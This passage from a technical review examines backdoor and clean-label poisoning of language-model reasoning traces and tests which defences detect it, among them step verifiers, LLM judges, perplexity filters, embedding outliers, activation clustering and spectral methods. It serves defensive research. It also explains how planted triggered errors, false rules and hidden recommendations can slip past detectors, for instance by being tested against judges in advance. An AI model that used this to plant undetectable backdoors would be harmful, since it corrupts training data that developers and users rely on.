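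In the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, the behaviours that are easiest to count were also the most successful, with rates of 69% to 98%, compared with 22% and 43% for the false concepts. Five results are too few to establish a rule, but one is plausible because a fixed name repeats the same tokens in every poisoned trace, which gives the student something consistent to learn and the defender something to count. Attackers may be able to avoid this trade-off. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that word-frequency filters and LLM judges did well on an ordinary backdoor dataset but caught at most 6% of the paper's own poisoned samples, about the rate at which they flagged clean data. Those samples are ordinary replies from a chat model, so the result would need to be confirmed for reasoning traces.

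## Steps that are plausible but subtly wrong

The false concepts that Chaudhari and colleagues planted appear as wrong statements in varied words, so a defender has no title or brand to count. A distributional test responds only to unusual text, and wrong statements need not be unusual. Such a test would keep a mistake that the teacher makes repeatedly, because that mistake is ordinary text, but would discard a trace that solves the salt problem correctly by a method the teacher never uses.

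### Slips, habits and planted errors

A wrong step can have three origins, and in the salt problem all three can leave the answer at 16%.

A random slip happens once. For example, step 4 of a trace might contain 200 + 300 = 600, but a later calculation still divides by 500, the correct sum. Another trace from the same teacher would probably not contain the error.

A habitual error recurs whenever its subject comes up. Suppose the teacher defines a 10% solution as 10 g of solute per 100 g of water, when the correct definition is 10 g per 100 g of solution. It still calculates the solute in 200 g of solution as 10% of 200 g, so its answer is correct, but the false definition appears in its traces about salt, sugar and acid.

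An attacker's error recurs under a specific condition, called the trigger. For example, the original trace ends by noting that 16% is closer to 20% than to 10% because there is more of the stronger solution. The attacker changes the reason to "because a mixture is always closer to its stronger ingredient". This is false, since mixing 300 g of the 10% solution with 200 g of the 20% solution gives 14%, which is closer to 10%. If the false claim appears only in traces about salt solutions, that topic is the trigger.

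A reader who spots one of these errors in a single trace can't tell where it came from, because the possible origins differ only in how the error repeats across many traces.

Education researchers call stable wrong procedures "malrules". *MalruleLib* (2026) turns known malrules into programs that write out the wrong steps consistently. Three large language models solved 68.5% of the problems correctly, but their accuracy was only 47.5% when they had to apply a misconception from a description. An attacker who asks a language model to write a false rule into many traces may therefore get traces that apply the rule less consistently than intended.

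### How often correct answers come with wrong steps

Researchers have known for years that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated from manual inspection that 8% of a model's correct answers on MATH rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did something similar with solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark.

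| Questions | Source | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | Zheng and colleagues | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | Zheng and colleagues | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | Zheng and colleagues | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Zheng and colleagues | 51.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | Yeadon and colleagues | 15.6% |

The rates depend on what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues included missing justifications, while Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims. Using a cruder standard, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) had reasoning that scored 3 or less out of 7. None of these studies sampled a public training set, so the rate in a dataset such as OpenThoughts-114k could differ.

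One reason for these errors is that a model can often reach the answer without the reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a small Qwen model answer problems without any working. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33 to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems on which its normal solution had jumped to the correct result without a derivation. Memorised answers are a likely explanation. Mang and colleagues then tested stronger models on 32 questions for which the small model had reached the correct answer only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 correct answers and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Because the questions were selected this way, these figures don't indicate the average rate.

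Most wrong steps behind correct answers have little effect on the answer. Of the 24 that Yeadon and colleagues found, eight were in explored branches or repaired later, seven were side remarks, seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't affect the result, and only two undermined the argument. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps depend on which in long traces by three reasoning models. They found that 79.6% of wrong steps led to no final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% into a wrong one. This helps an attacker, because a planted error that doesn't contribute to the answer resembles the most common kind of accidental error.

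Ordinary training can also raise the error rate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a DeepSeek teacher's traces for medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of its steps that an LLM judge marked as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinicians who checked a sample were less strict than the judge, but they also found an increase, of about 13 points. The judge marked only 17.3% of the teacher's steps as wrong, so the student did not just copy its errors from the data. Part of the increase came from the 4.3% of traces that the teacher wrote while it could see the correct answer. A developer who sees more wrong steps after fine-tuning therefore can't conclude that the data were poisoned. If the developer publishes the student's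 traces, the next student's training data will have a higher background error rate.

The natural rate of wrong steps limits how well even a perfect step verifier can separate poisoned traces from clean ones. If a share w of clean traces contain a wrong step, the verifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of w. In a dataset of 1,000 traces, 10 of them poisoned, it would flag all 10 along with about 154 clean traces at the physics rate of 15.6%, or 513 at the Omni-MATH rate. Deleting every flagged trace would stop the attack, but at the Omni-MATH rate it would also remove about half the dataset.

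### Wrong traces that do little harm

Developers might accept some wrong steps in training traces if student models didn't learn from them, and several experiments suggest that the students mostly don't. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% on four mathematics benchmarks after training on traces with correct answers, and 63.1% after training on the same number with wrong answers. Without this training, it scored 56.7%. Disrupting the sequence of steps did much more harm. Shuffling all the steps lowered the score to 56.1%, and inserting the most extra steps lowered it to 44.5%, well below the score without training.

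Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They collected 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems and trained one set of students on the 22,222 with correct answers and another on the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers. The researchers also tested a 4-billion-parameter student on the same problems it had seen solved wrongly. It got 34.6% right, compared with 13.1% before training and 36.4% for its counterpart trained on correct solutions. So it had learned how to work through a problem without memorising the particular mistakes.

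Other results count against filtering. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 with correct answers. This doesn't show that wrong answers help a student, because the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large and kept the long attempts at hard problems. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a stronger model's traces with wrong answers can train a student better than correct solutions written by people, probably because model-written text is closer to what the student would write. Such results give developers another reason to keep traces with wrong answers, including any that are poisoned.

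Random errors do little harm because they are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose someone replaces 70% of the digits in a set of traces with random ones from 0 to 9. A tenth of the replacements are correct by chance, so the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will be right. If all the digits are random, each has a 10% chance and the student has nothing to learn, which fits the collapse in accuracy at that level.

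Whether an error spreads to later steps also matters. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a small model on program-written traces for addition and for finding medians. When they corrupted digits after the trace was complete, so that later steps still followed from the right values, the model learned addition perfectly even with 70% of digits wrong in every trace. When they introduced errors during the calculation, so that later steps built on them, much lower error levels did damage. They suggest that a model can ignore a local error and use earlier correct steps instead.

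*Beyond Semantics* found that swapping in traces from other problems can have little effect on answers, even though the traces lose their meaning. As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy fell at first but then recovered fully, and the researchers conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, however, swapped traces did not help on problems of familiar length. Models trained on them answered 82% of those problems correctly, while a model trained with no traces answered 88%. On longer problems, the models trained on swapped traces did little better than always answering zero.

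### Wrong traces that teach a rule

A false rule that repeats is a different case. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions his generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

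When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution a probability of 59.0%, so training had partly discounted the errors. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, the probability was 48.8%, so training had not discounted the rule. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the models wrote their own solutions, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right and those trained on the false rule got 35.5% right.

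In one variant, which resembles a trigger, the form of the wrong solution depended on a digit visible in the problem, so a model could learn which error to expect. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the share for the correct solution fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one used in training.

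This is quite different from trace poisoning, because half of Krestnikov's data was wrong and his models had no earlier knowledge to contradict it. He also withdrew his first explanation, that models prefer whatever is easiest to compress, after his own controls failed to support it. One of his simple false rules was also discounted, for unknown reasons. But the main contrast, between random and consistent errors, is plausible for traces too. Random slips in traces on salt solutions differ from one another and mostly cancel out, while a false statement that appears in most of the traces becomes the most likely thing for the student to write.

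The effect of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned traces within the topic. If 10 of 200 salt traces contain the false rule and the rest give the true reason, a student model that reproduces these frequencies will write the false rule about 5% of the time. In experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, models learned false concepts from only 10 poisoned traces, but little in the dataset contradicted those traces.

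### What step verifiers can check

A step verifier judges whether a step is correct, so it can find errors that look ordinary. One kind, the process reward model, is trained on solutions with a label for every step and then scores the steps of new solutions. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, one of the verifiers that Zheng and colleagues tested, was trained instead on estimates of how likely each step was to lead to the correct final answer. These labels are badly suited to detecting clean-label poison, because a false step that doesn't change the final answer gets a good score.

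Zheng and colleagues found that the process reward models available in 2024 did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) later compared verifiers on the benchmark Zheng and colleagues used. It reports a very low score for a verifier trained on pseudo-labels, which are automatic substitutes for real labels, and the highest score for the verifier with the most step-level supervision.

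Measured accuracy also leaves out the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mainly because the experts couldn't agree on which step was the first wrong one. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which extends such tests to logic and science, discarded about 15%.

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight recent LLM judges and report their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed. Guessing gives 0.5. Six of the judges scored below 0.65. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.844, flagging 73% of flawed traces and 4% of sound ones. That is good enough to be useful, but many of those flawed traces had wrong answers. Among traces with correct answers, the group that includes clean-label poison, the eight judges averaged only 0.586, which means they flagged flawed traces about 17 percentage points more often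 than sound ones.

Giving the judges the correct answer didn't help them find errors in flawed traces with correct answers. The share of these traces they caught fell by 8 points, a drop that could be chance. Their average score over all traces rose from 0.637 to 0.796, partly because they flagged fewer sound traces, but they caught more flawed traces only where the answer was wrong. In another experiment, Yeadon and colleagues told the judges that wrong answers were correct. The judges then passed 55% of the traces in which they had previously identified the exact wrong step. None of the errors in this study were planted. An attacker could test planted errors on several judges and keep those the judges miss.

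Running a program is more reliable for the steps it can handle, such as arithmetic and code. Checking the arithmetic would expose 200 + 300 = 600, but not the error in "10% of 300 g is 30 g" when the 300 g belong to the 20% solution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* measured how often this kind of error occurs, using synthetic word problems whose generator records the quantities each step should use. On the hardest problems, 51% of the invalid traces behind correct answers passed every check of form and arithmetic, and nearly all of these had used the wrong quantities. The researchers found them only because they had the generator's record, which public traces lack.

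Formal proof checking is stricter still, because a checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. But somebody first has to translate the trace into the checker's language, and the translator may silently repair or omit a faulty step. The checker would reject the false rule about mixtures if a translator stated it as a general claim. The solution doesn't depend on this rule, though, so a translator who only wants to prove that the answer is 16% would have no reason to include it.

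Neither method can check most claims about medicine, law or history, because checking them requires knowing the facts. LLM judges can try, but in the medical study by Jiang and colleagues, two of the smaller judges agreed only moderately on which steps were wrong. Some planted behaviours, such as skipping the final check whenever a question concerns salt solutions, contain no false step for a verifier to find.

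A defender who can't tell whether a step is correct can sometimes check how common it is instead. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a filter that collects many traces for the same question, keeps the steps most of them share and drops the rest. If errors are rare, this removes wrong steps because few traces share them. It should work on random slips, and also on planted errors if the other traces come from a source the attacker hasn't touched. It would keep a teacher's habitual errors, because most of that teacher's traces contain them.

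### Searching for one repeated error

Suppose a defender has a verifier that finds every wrong step and names the error. A dataset contains 200 traces on salt solutions, and honest traces make one particular error 2% of the time, so the expected number of these errors is 4. An attacker adds the error to 10 more traces, which raises the expected total to 14.

If honest errors occur independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With a mean of λ = 4, the probability of 14 or more is

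P(X ≥ 14) = Σ_{k≥14} e^(−4) · 4^k / k! ≈ 0.000076

or about 1 in 13,000. If the defender had named this topic and this error beforehand, that would be strong evidence of tampering.

Usually they can't name them. With 100 topics and 100 kinds of error there are 10,000 topic–error pairs. If each has a mean of 4, chance alone will produce an average of 0.76 pairs with 14 or more errors, and at least one such pair in about 53% of clean datasets. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the defender has to raise the cut-off as the search widens:

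| Pairs tested | Errors needed to raise the alarm | Chance that 10 planted errors are detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100% |
| 50 | 12 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 21% |

Every row has the same number of planted errors. A defender who can list the 50 most damaging errors, such as wrong drug doses or insecure coding habits, is in a much better position than one who searches for every possible error.

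These figures are optimistic for three reasons. First, the verifier won't find every error. If it finds 70%, the expected counts drop to 2.8 and about 10, and for a pair named beforehand, the probability of a count that high by chance rises from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 1,500. Second, the defender has to estimate the natural rate. If the estimate comes from only 200 reference traces containing 4 errors, the comparison is 14 against 4, and equal true rates would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about once in 65 times. Third, natural rates differ between pairs. If a teacher's habit raises the rate for one pair to 5%, the expected number of honest errors is 10, and there is a 14% chance of 14 or more.

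Deleting suspicious traces is easier than proving that somebody planted them. In this example, the 10,000 pairs contain about 40,000 honest errors across 20,000 traces, an average of two per trace, so deleting every trace with an error would leave only about 14% of the dataset. The defender could instead delete only the traces that contributed errors to pairs with at least 10 errors. About 81 innocent pairs would reach that cut-off by chance, and the planted pair always would. This would remove all 10 poisoned traces, along with about 4% of the dataset.

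An attacker could try to hide in a rare topic instead, as with the omitted check, but a low natural error rate makes this much harder. Honest traces omit the final check 30% of the time, so ten omissions in ten traces could be a coincidence in a wide search. If an error's natural rate is 2%, ten identical errors in ten traces would occur by chance about once in 10¹⁷ times, which is too rare to be a coincidence in any realistic search. The errors could still come from a teacher's habit. To rule that out, the defender would need clean traces from the same teacher on the same topic, and for a rare topic there may not be any.

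## What screening tests measure and what each one assumes

A step verifier needs a way to determine what is true. Most screening tests avoid that problem by reducing each sample to a score or a point in space and flagging the samples far from the rest. A test like this finds poison only if the poison is unusual in what the test measures.

### Perplexity thresholds

For a trace with tokens r₁ to r_T, written in response to a question q,

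perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(rₜ | q, earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives to each token. The defender picks a cut-off that few reference traces exceed and discards every sample above it. This assumes that attackers write less predictable text than honest sources do. The assumption was reasonable for triggers such as "cf", but language models now write much of the poison, and other language models can predict it easily. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned samples were biased replies to queries. Their average perplexity was 7.8, against 14.1 for clean replies, so a filter would have discarded clean data first. The filter that Chaudhari and colleagues tried on poisoned traces also did slightly worse than deleting at random.

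### What averaging does to a local change

A local change, such as BadChain's extra step, barely moves the perplexity of a long trace. The same is true of embeddings and activations averaged over tokens. If an altered step moves its own score by δ, the average over T steps moves by δ/T. A test has to distinguish this shift from the differences between clean traces, which come largely from subject and difficulty and so don't vanish as traces get longer.

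Suppose one altered step scores 5 units above normal, and the averages of clean traces typically differ by 0.5 units. In the six-step salt trace, that step raises the average by 0.83 units, more than the typical difference. In a 200-step trace, it raises the average by 0.025 units, a twentieth of the typical difference.

The defender can instead score each trace by its most unusual step. A longer trace has more chances to contain an odd step, so the cut-off must rise with length, but only slowly. If the scores of clean steps are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 5% false alarm rate per trace requires a cut-off of 2.4 for six steps and 3.5 for 200. A planted step whose score is raised by 5 would still exceed the higher cut-off about 94% of the time. Real traces contain false starts and strange notation, so the cut-off would have to be higher in practice.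 Neither score helps if the altered step isn't an outlier. For example, the false claim that a mixture is always closer to its stronger ingredient may not look unusual.

### Outliers among text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The defender treats each sample's list as a point and looks for points far from the others.

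The isolation forest is a standard way to do this. It repeatedly cuts the space at a random place along a random coordinate until every point is alone, and does this many times over. A remote point is alone after a few cuts, while a point in a crowd takes many. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

where h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical point among n. For 256 points, c is about 10.2. A typical point therefore scores 0.5, and a point that is alone after three cuts scores 0.82.

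The method assumes that poisoned samples are few and far from everything else. An honest trace on a rare subject is also far from everything else, so it gets a high anomaly score. If an attacker adds one sentence to a long chemistry solution, the sample stays close to other chemistry solutions, and the method can miss it. Poisoned samples can also be harder to detect when several are similar, because they form a small cluster that takes more cuts to separate.

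### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives a whole sample and a list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. It can detect a contradiction or an irrelevant remark that barely affects perplexity, but only if the fault is visible in a single sample and the criteria cover it. Hartman and colleagues asked their judge to rate coherence, fluency and completeness, and told it not to check whether the answer was correct. Such a judge would probably give full marks to a salt trace containing the false rule about mixtures. Poisoned data can also get past a judge that looks for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which training data passed a safety screen and still made a model misaligned.

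### Four detectors on OpenMathInstruct

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) compared several of these approaches on the same poison. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 clean ones from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of math problems with solutions. The poison is meant to make the trained model reveal questions that other people contributed. Each poisoned sample pairs a request for a problem on some topic with a genuine problem. With these samples in its training data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 8.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without them. None of the poisoned samples contains an altered trace or a wrong step, so the results don't carry over directly to poisoned reasoning.

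The screening tests included three anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text. DATE trains a model on prediction tasks about tokens and whole sequences. SIK converts embeddings into sparse features, using an idea related to the isolation forest. Each detector was set to flag 2% of the samples because roughly that share was poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know. An LLM judge also checked each sample for relevance, safety and privacy. In the table, the first figure is the share of poisoned samples that were flagged, and the second is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

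| Detector | Request only | Response only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% / 0% | 38.8% / 36.9% | 14.3% / 13.6% |
| DATE | 40.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SIK | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% |
| LLM judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% / 1.7% |

Furukawa and Oprea write that most configurations detected no poison, but their table shows no detections for five of the ten. The judge was no better than chance, since the published rates imply that it also flagged nearly 5% of the clean samples.

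DATE's 40% detection rate is weak evidence that it works. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and the rates imply that only about five distinct poisoned requests were left. DATE flagged two of them, along with about 100 clean requests. Each poisoned request therefore appeared about 20 times before the duplicates were removed, so counting repeated requests would probably have exposed the attack.

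CVDD on responses gave the best result, and it is useful despite its low F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines the two figures in the table). More than a third of the samples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 2% of the whole dataset. Anyone who read the hundred or so flagged samples would find dozens of odd ones and could reject the dataset. Deleting only the flagged samples would be much less effective, because about 60 poisoned samples would remain, and 50 were enough to implant a backdoor in another of the paper's experiments.

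The poor results are also weak evidence of how far apart the two distributions are. Clean responses solve a problem and poisoned ones pose a problem, so a program that checked for this difference could find nearly all the poisoned responses. The detectors instead tested for text that is unusual in general, and a mathematics problem isn't unusual in a mathematics dataset.

### Activation clustering

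Other methods train a model on the suspect data and then examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a sample. These activations may differ between poisoned and clean samples even if the texts look alike.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to classifiers in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained classifier gives the stickered signs the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, and the difference should show in its activations. The method takes all samples with one label, records their activations in the last hidden layer, reduces these to a few dimensions, and sorts them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. On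 handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, it put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in a different group from the clean ones.

K-means always produces two groups, even if every sample is clean, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the split means anything. One sign is size, because clean data tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poison formed a small group. Another is the silhouette score. For each point, it is

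(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to points in its own group and b the average distance to points in the other. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if the average exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

These checks are unreliable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing backdoor images, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) adds a cut-off so that not every clean class triggers a false alarm, but some false positives remain.

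Reasoning traces have no class labels, so the defender would have to cluster all of them together. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) does this for search queries and treats the smaller group as suspicious. In a dataset of mostly mathematics traces with some programming traces, the smaller group would probably be the programming traces.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a group. They also train a model on the suspect data and work through it one class at a time. Each sample x has a representation R(x), its list of activations in a late layer. The procedure is:

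1. Compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
2. Find the direction v along which the centred points spread most, called the top singular direction.
3. Give each sample the score sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that could be poisoned, and train a new model on the rest.

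In a two-dimensional example, there are eight clean samples, two at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two poisoned samples at (5, 0). The average of all ten is (1, 0). After centring, the clean samples have a horizontal coordinate of 0 or −2, and the poisoned ones have 4. The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 4 × 0 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 48, and the squared vertical ones add up to 8, so v is horizontal. The clean samples score 0 or 4, and the poisoned ones score 16. Removing the three highest-scoring samples therefore takes out both poisoned samples and one clean one.

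If we spread the clean samples out vertically to (±1, ±4) and leave the poison where it was, the squared vertical coordinates add up to 8 × 16 = 128. This is more than the horizontal total of 48, so v is vertical. Every clean sample scores 16 and both poisoned samples score 0. The method removes three clean samples, and the share of poison rises from 20% to 29%.

The method therefore assumes that poison causes the largest variation in the data. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if

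‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where μ_P and μ_Q are the average representations of clean and poisoned samples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either kind in any direction, and ε is the share of poison. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first example, the squared distance is 25 and the condition asks for 30, yet the method succeeds. When poison is rare, the required distance is very large: 7.7σ for 10% poison, 24.5σ for 1% and 245σ for 0.01%.

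Training can create large distances because the trigger predicts the planted label so well that the model learns to amplify it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 in each class, the method often removed all the poisoned images. It failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the images themselves.

If the poison has no visible trigger or wrong label, a screening test may have no signal to amplify. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested this with 100 correctly labelled poisoned images, none with a visible trigger, among 800. The defence was told which class to examine and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poison. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied a case closer to clean-label traces, in which the attacker keeps the description of a programming task but replaces the secure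 solution with an insecure one that does the same job. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could isolate these samples.

The settings also matter a lot. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found that the usual settings were suboptimal in two thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. They compared settings by measuring how often the backdoor still worked. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this.

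### SPECTRE

The failure in the second example can be fixed by dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation of the clean samples, which is 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. This rescaling, called whitening, moves the points back to where they were in the first example. But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. If they measure the spread from all ten samples, the variance after rescaling is exactly 1 both horizontally and vertically, so no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the same thing happens in high dimensions.

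Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, estimate the spread of the clean data with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small share of outliers. They first reduce the representations to a smaller number of dimensions, then make the robust estimate, whiten the data, and score each whitened point h by

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the whitened points (it records how much they vary in each direction), I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. At α = 0, the score measures distance from the centre, weighting all directions equally. As α grows, it approaches the squared projection from spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives more weight to directions with excess variance without relying on only one. This helps if the attacker uses several versions of a trigger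 that each move the samples in a different direction.

SPECTRE did much better than spectral signatures on CIFAR-10. With 250 poisoned images in one class, a simple pixel trigger worked 89.0% of the time without a defence, 88.0% after filtering with spectral signatures and 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures raised the success rate from 62.7% to 83.4%, because they removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. Clustering only reduced the success rate from 94.2% to 82.0%, even with 500 poisoned images.

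SPECTRE requires more assumptions than spectral signatures. The theory behind its robust estimate requires clean representations to follow a normal distribution. It also requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. For 20 dimensions and 1% poison, that is about 4 million. The experiments succeeded with 5,000 images per class, so fewer samples were evidently enough there, but that does not guarantee the same for other data. The defender must also supply an estimate of ε. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on a different attack and found that it could not separate poisoned from clean samples on CIFAR-10 and gave inconsistent results across datasets.

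### Using these methods on traces

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, short texts and code. To screen reasoning traces, a defender would have to work without class labels and represent thousands of tokens as a single point. Averaging the activations of all tokens would dilute a local change, and using only the last token might miss it. Clean-label poison also lacks the wrong labels that strongly push a classifier to separate poisoned samples from clean ones during training.

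*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising result. It computes each sample's gradient, the adjustment that training on that sample alone would make to part of the model, and measures whether the gradient is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. The method assumes that a poisoned sample's gradient is more spread out because the sample has to teach both the task and the backdoor. On four collections of short questions and answers, it caught every poisoned sample, including those with Bible-style triggers. With ONION as the defense, the Bible-style backdoor still succeeded 93 to 99% of the time. On one of the four collections, the published scores imply that GradSentry also discarded roughly 8 to 10% of the clean samples. However, every poisoned reply contained the same malicious link, so the method may have detected the link rather than the trigger.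 A clean-label trace need not contain any fixed output, and in a long trace the gradient from thousands of ordinary tokens could hide the effect of one altered step.

Many defences, including perplexity cut-offs, also assume that their reference data is clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on images in which poisoning less than 1% of the trusted data made five such defences collapse. Public trace datasets draw on common sources, so a defender's reference traces could contain the same poison as the suspect ones. Han and colleagues use a few known examples of both poisoned and clean data. In every test of an attack without a trigger, they found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Similarly, if one trace naming an invented textbook were confirmed as poisoned, the others that name it would be easy to find.

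### Antidistillation: effect against visibility

In antidistillation, a teacher model's owner alters its traces to make them worse training data. This work shows how visible a change has to be before it affects a student. Hartman and colleagues compare two methods. Antidistillation Sampling (ADS) changes how each token is chosen, favouring tokens that should harm a student. Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), their own method, deletes up to k sentences from the finished trace. It starts with sentences that express doubt, make plans or check results, and it prefers those that strongly influence later sentences. In the salt trace, it would delete the final check before any of the calculations.

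The table shows their results on MATH competition problems. The perplexity ratio compares altered traces with unaltered ones, and the judge scores from 1 to 5.

| Alteration | Perplexity ratio | Judge's score | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.62 | 54.7% |
| ADS, weakest setting | 1.02 | 4.44 | 53.8% |
| ADS, strongest setting | 1.02 | 2.97 | 40.2% |
| TARS, 5 sentences | 1.24 | 4.34 | 54.7% |
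| TARS, 10 sentences | 1.46 | 4.05 | 54.7% |
| TARS, 20 sentences | 1.99 | 3.00 | 54.7% |
| TARS, 30 sentences | 2.75 | 2.56 | 54.7% |

With TARS, both measures got steadily worse as the number of deletions grew, and so did the student's accuracy in most of the experiments on MATH. Deleting random sentences did much less harm, so the effect depends on which sentences are missing as well as how many. TARS did not reduce students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, although its deletions were just as visible there.

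ADS barely changes perplexity, but its traces are easy to detect by counting repetitions. At one of the middle settings, perplexity rose by only 7%, yet 59.5% of the traces were degenerate, meaning that they repeated one token at least ten times in a row or consisted mostly of repeated phrases. Only 1.0% of unaltered traces were degenerate, so the total variation distance between altered and unaltered traces is at least 0.58. Perplexity probably rises so little because the predictable loops offset the strange tokens.

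Visible damage is also easier to undo. Hartman and colleagues simulated a copier who requests four traces for each problem and keeps the longest correct one. This selection raised the student's accuracy from 7.9% to 11.0% under ADS, while accuracy under TARS stayed at about 11.9%.

An attacker planting a backdoor has an easier task than a teacher model's owner using antidistillation, which alters every trace to weaken a student's general ability. Chaudhari and colleagues planted a product recommendation with only ten altered traces.

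### A limit that grows with each deletion

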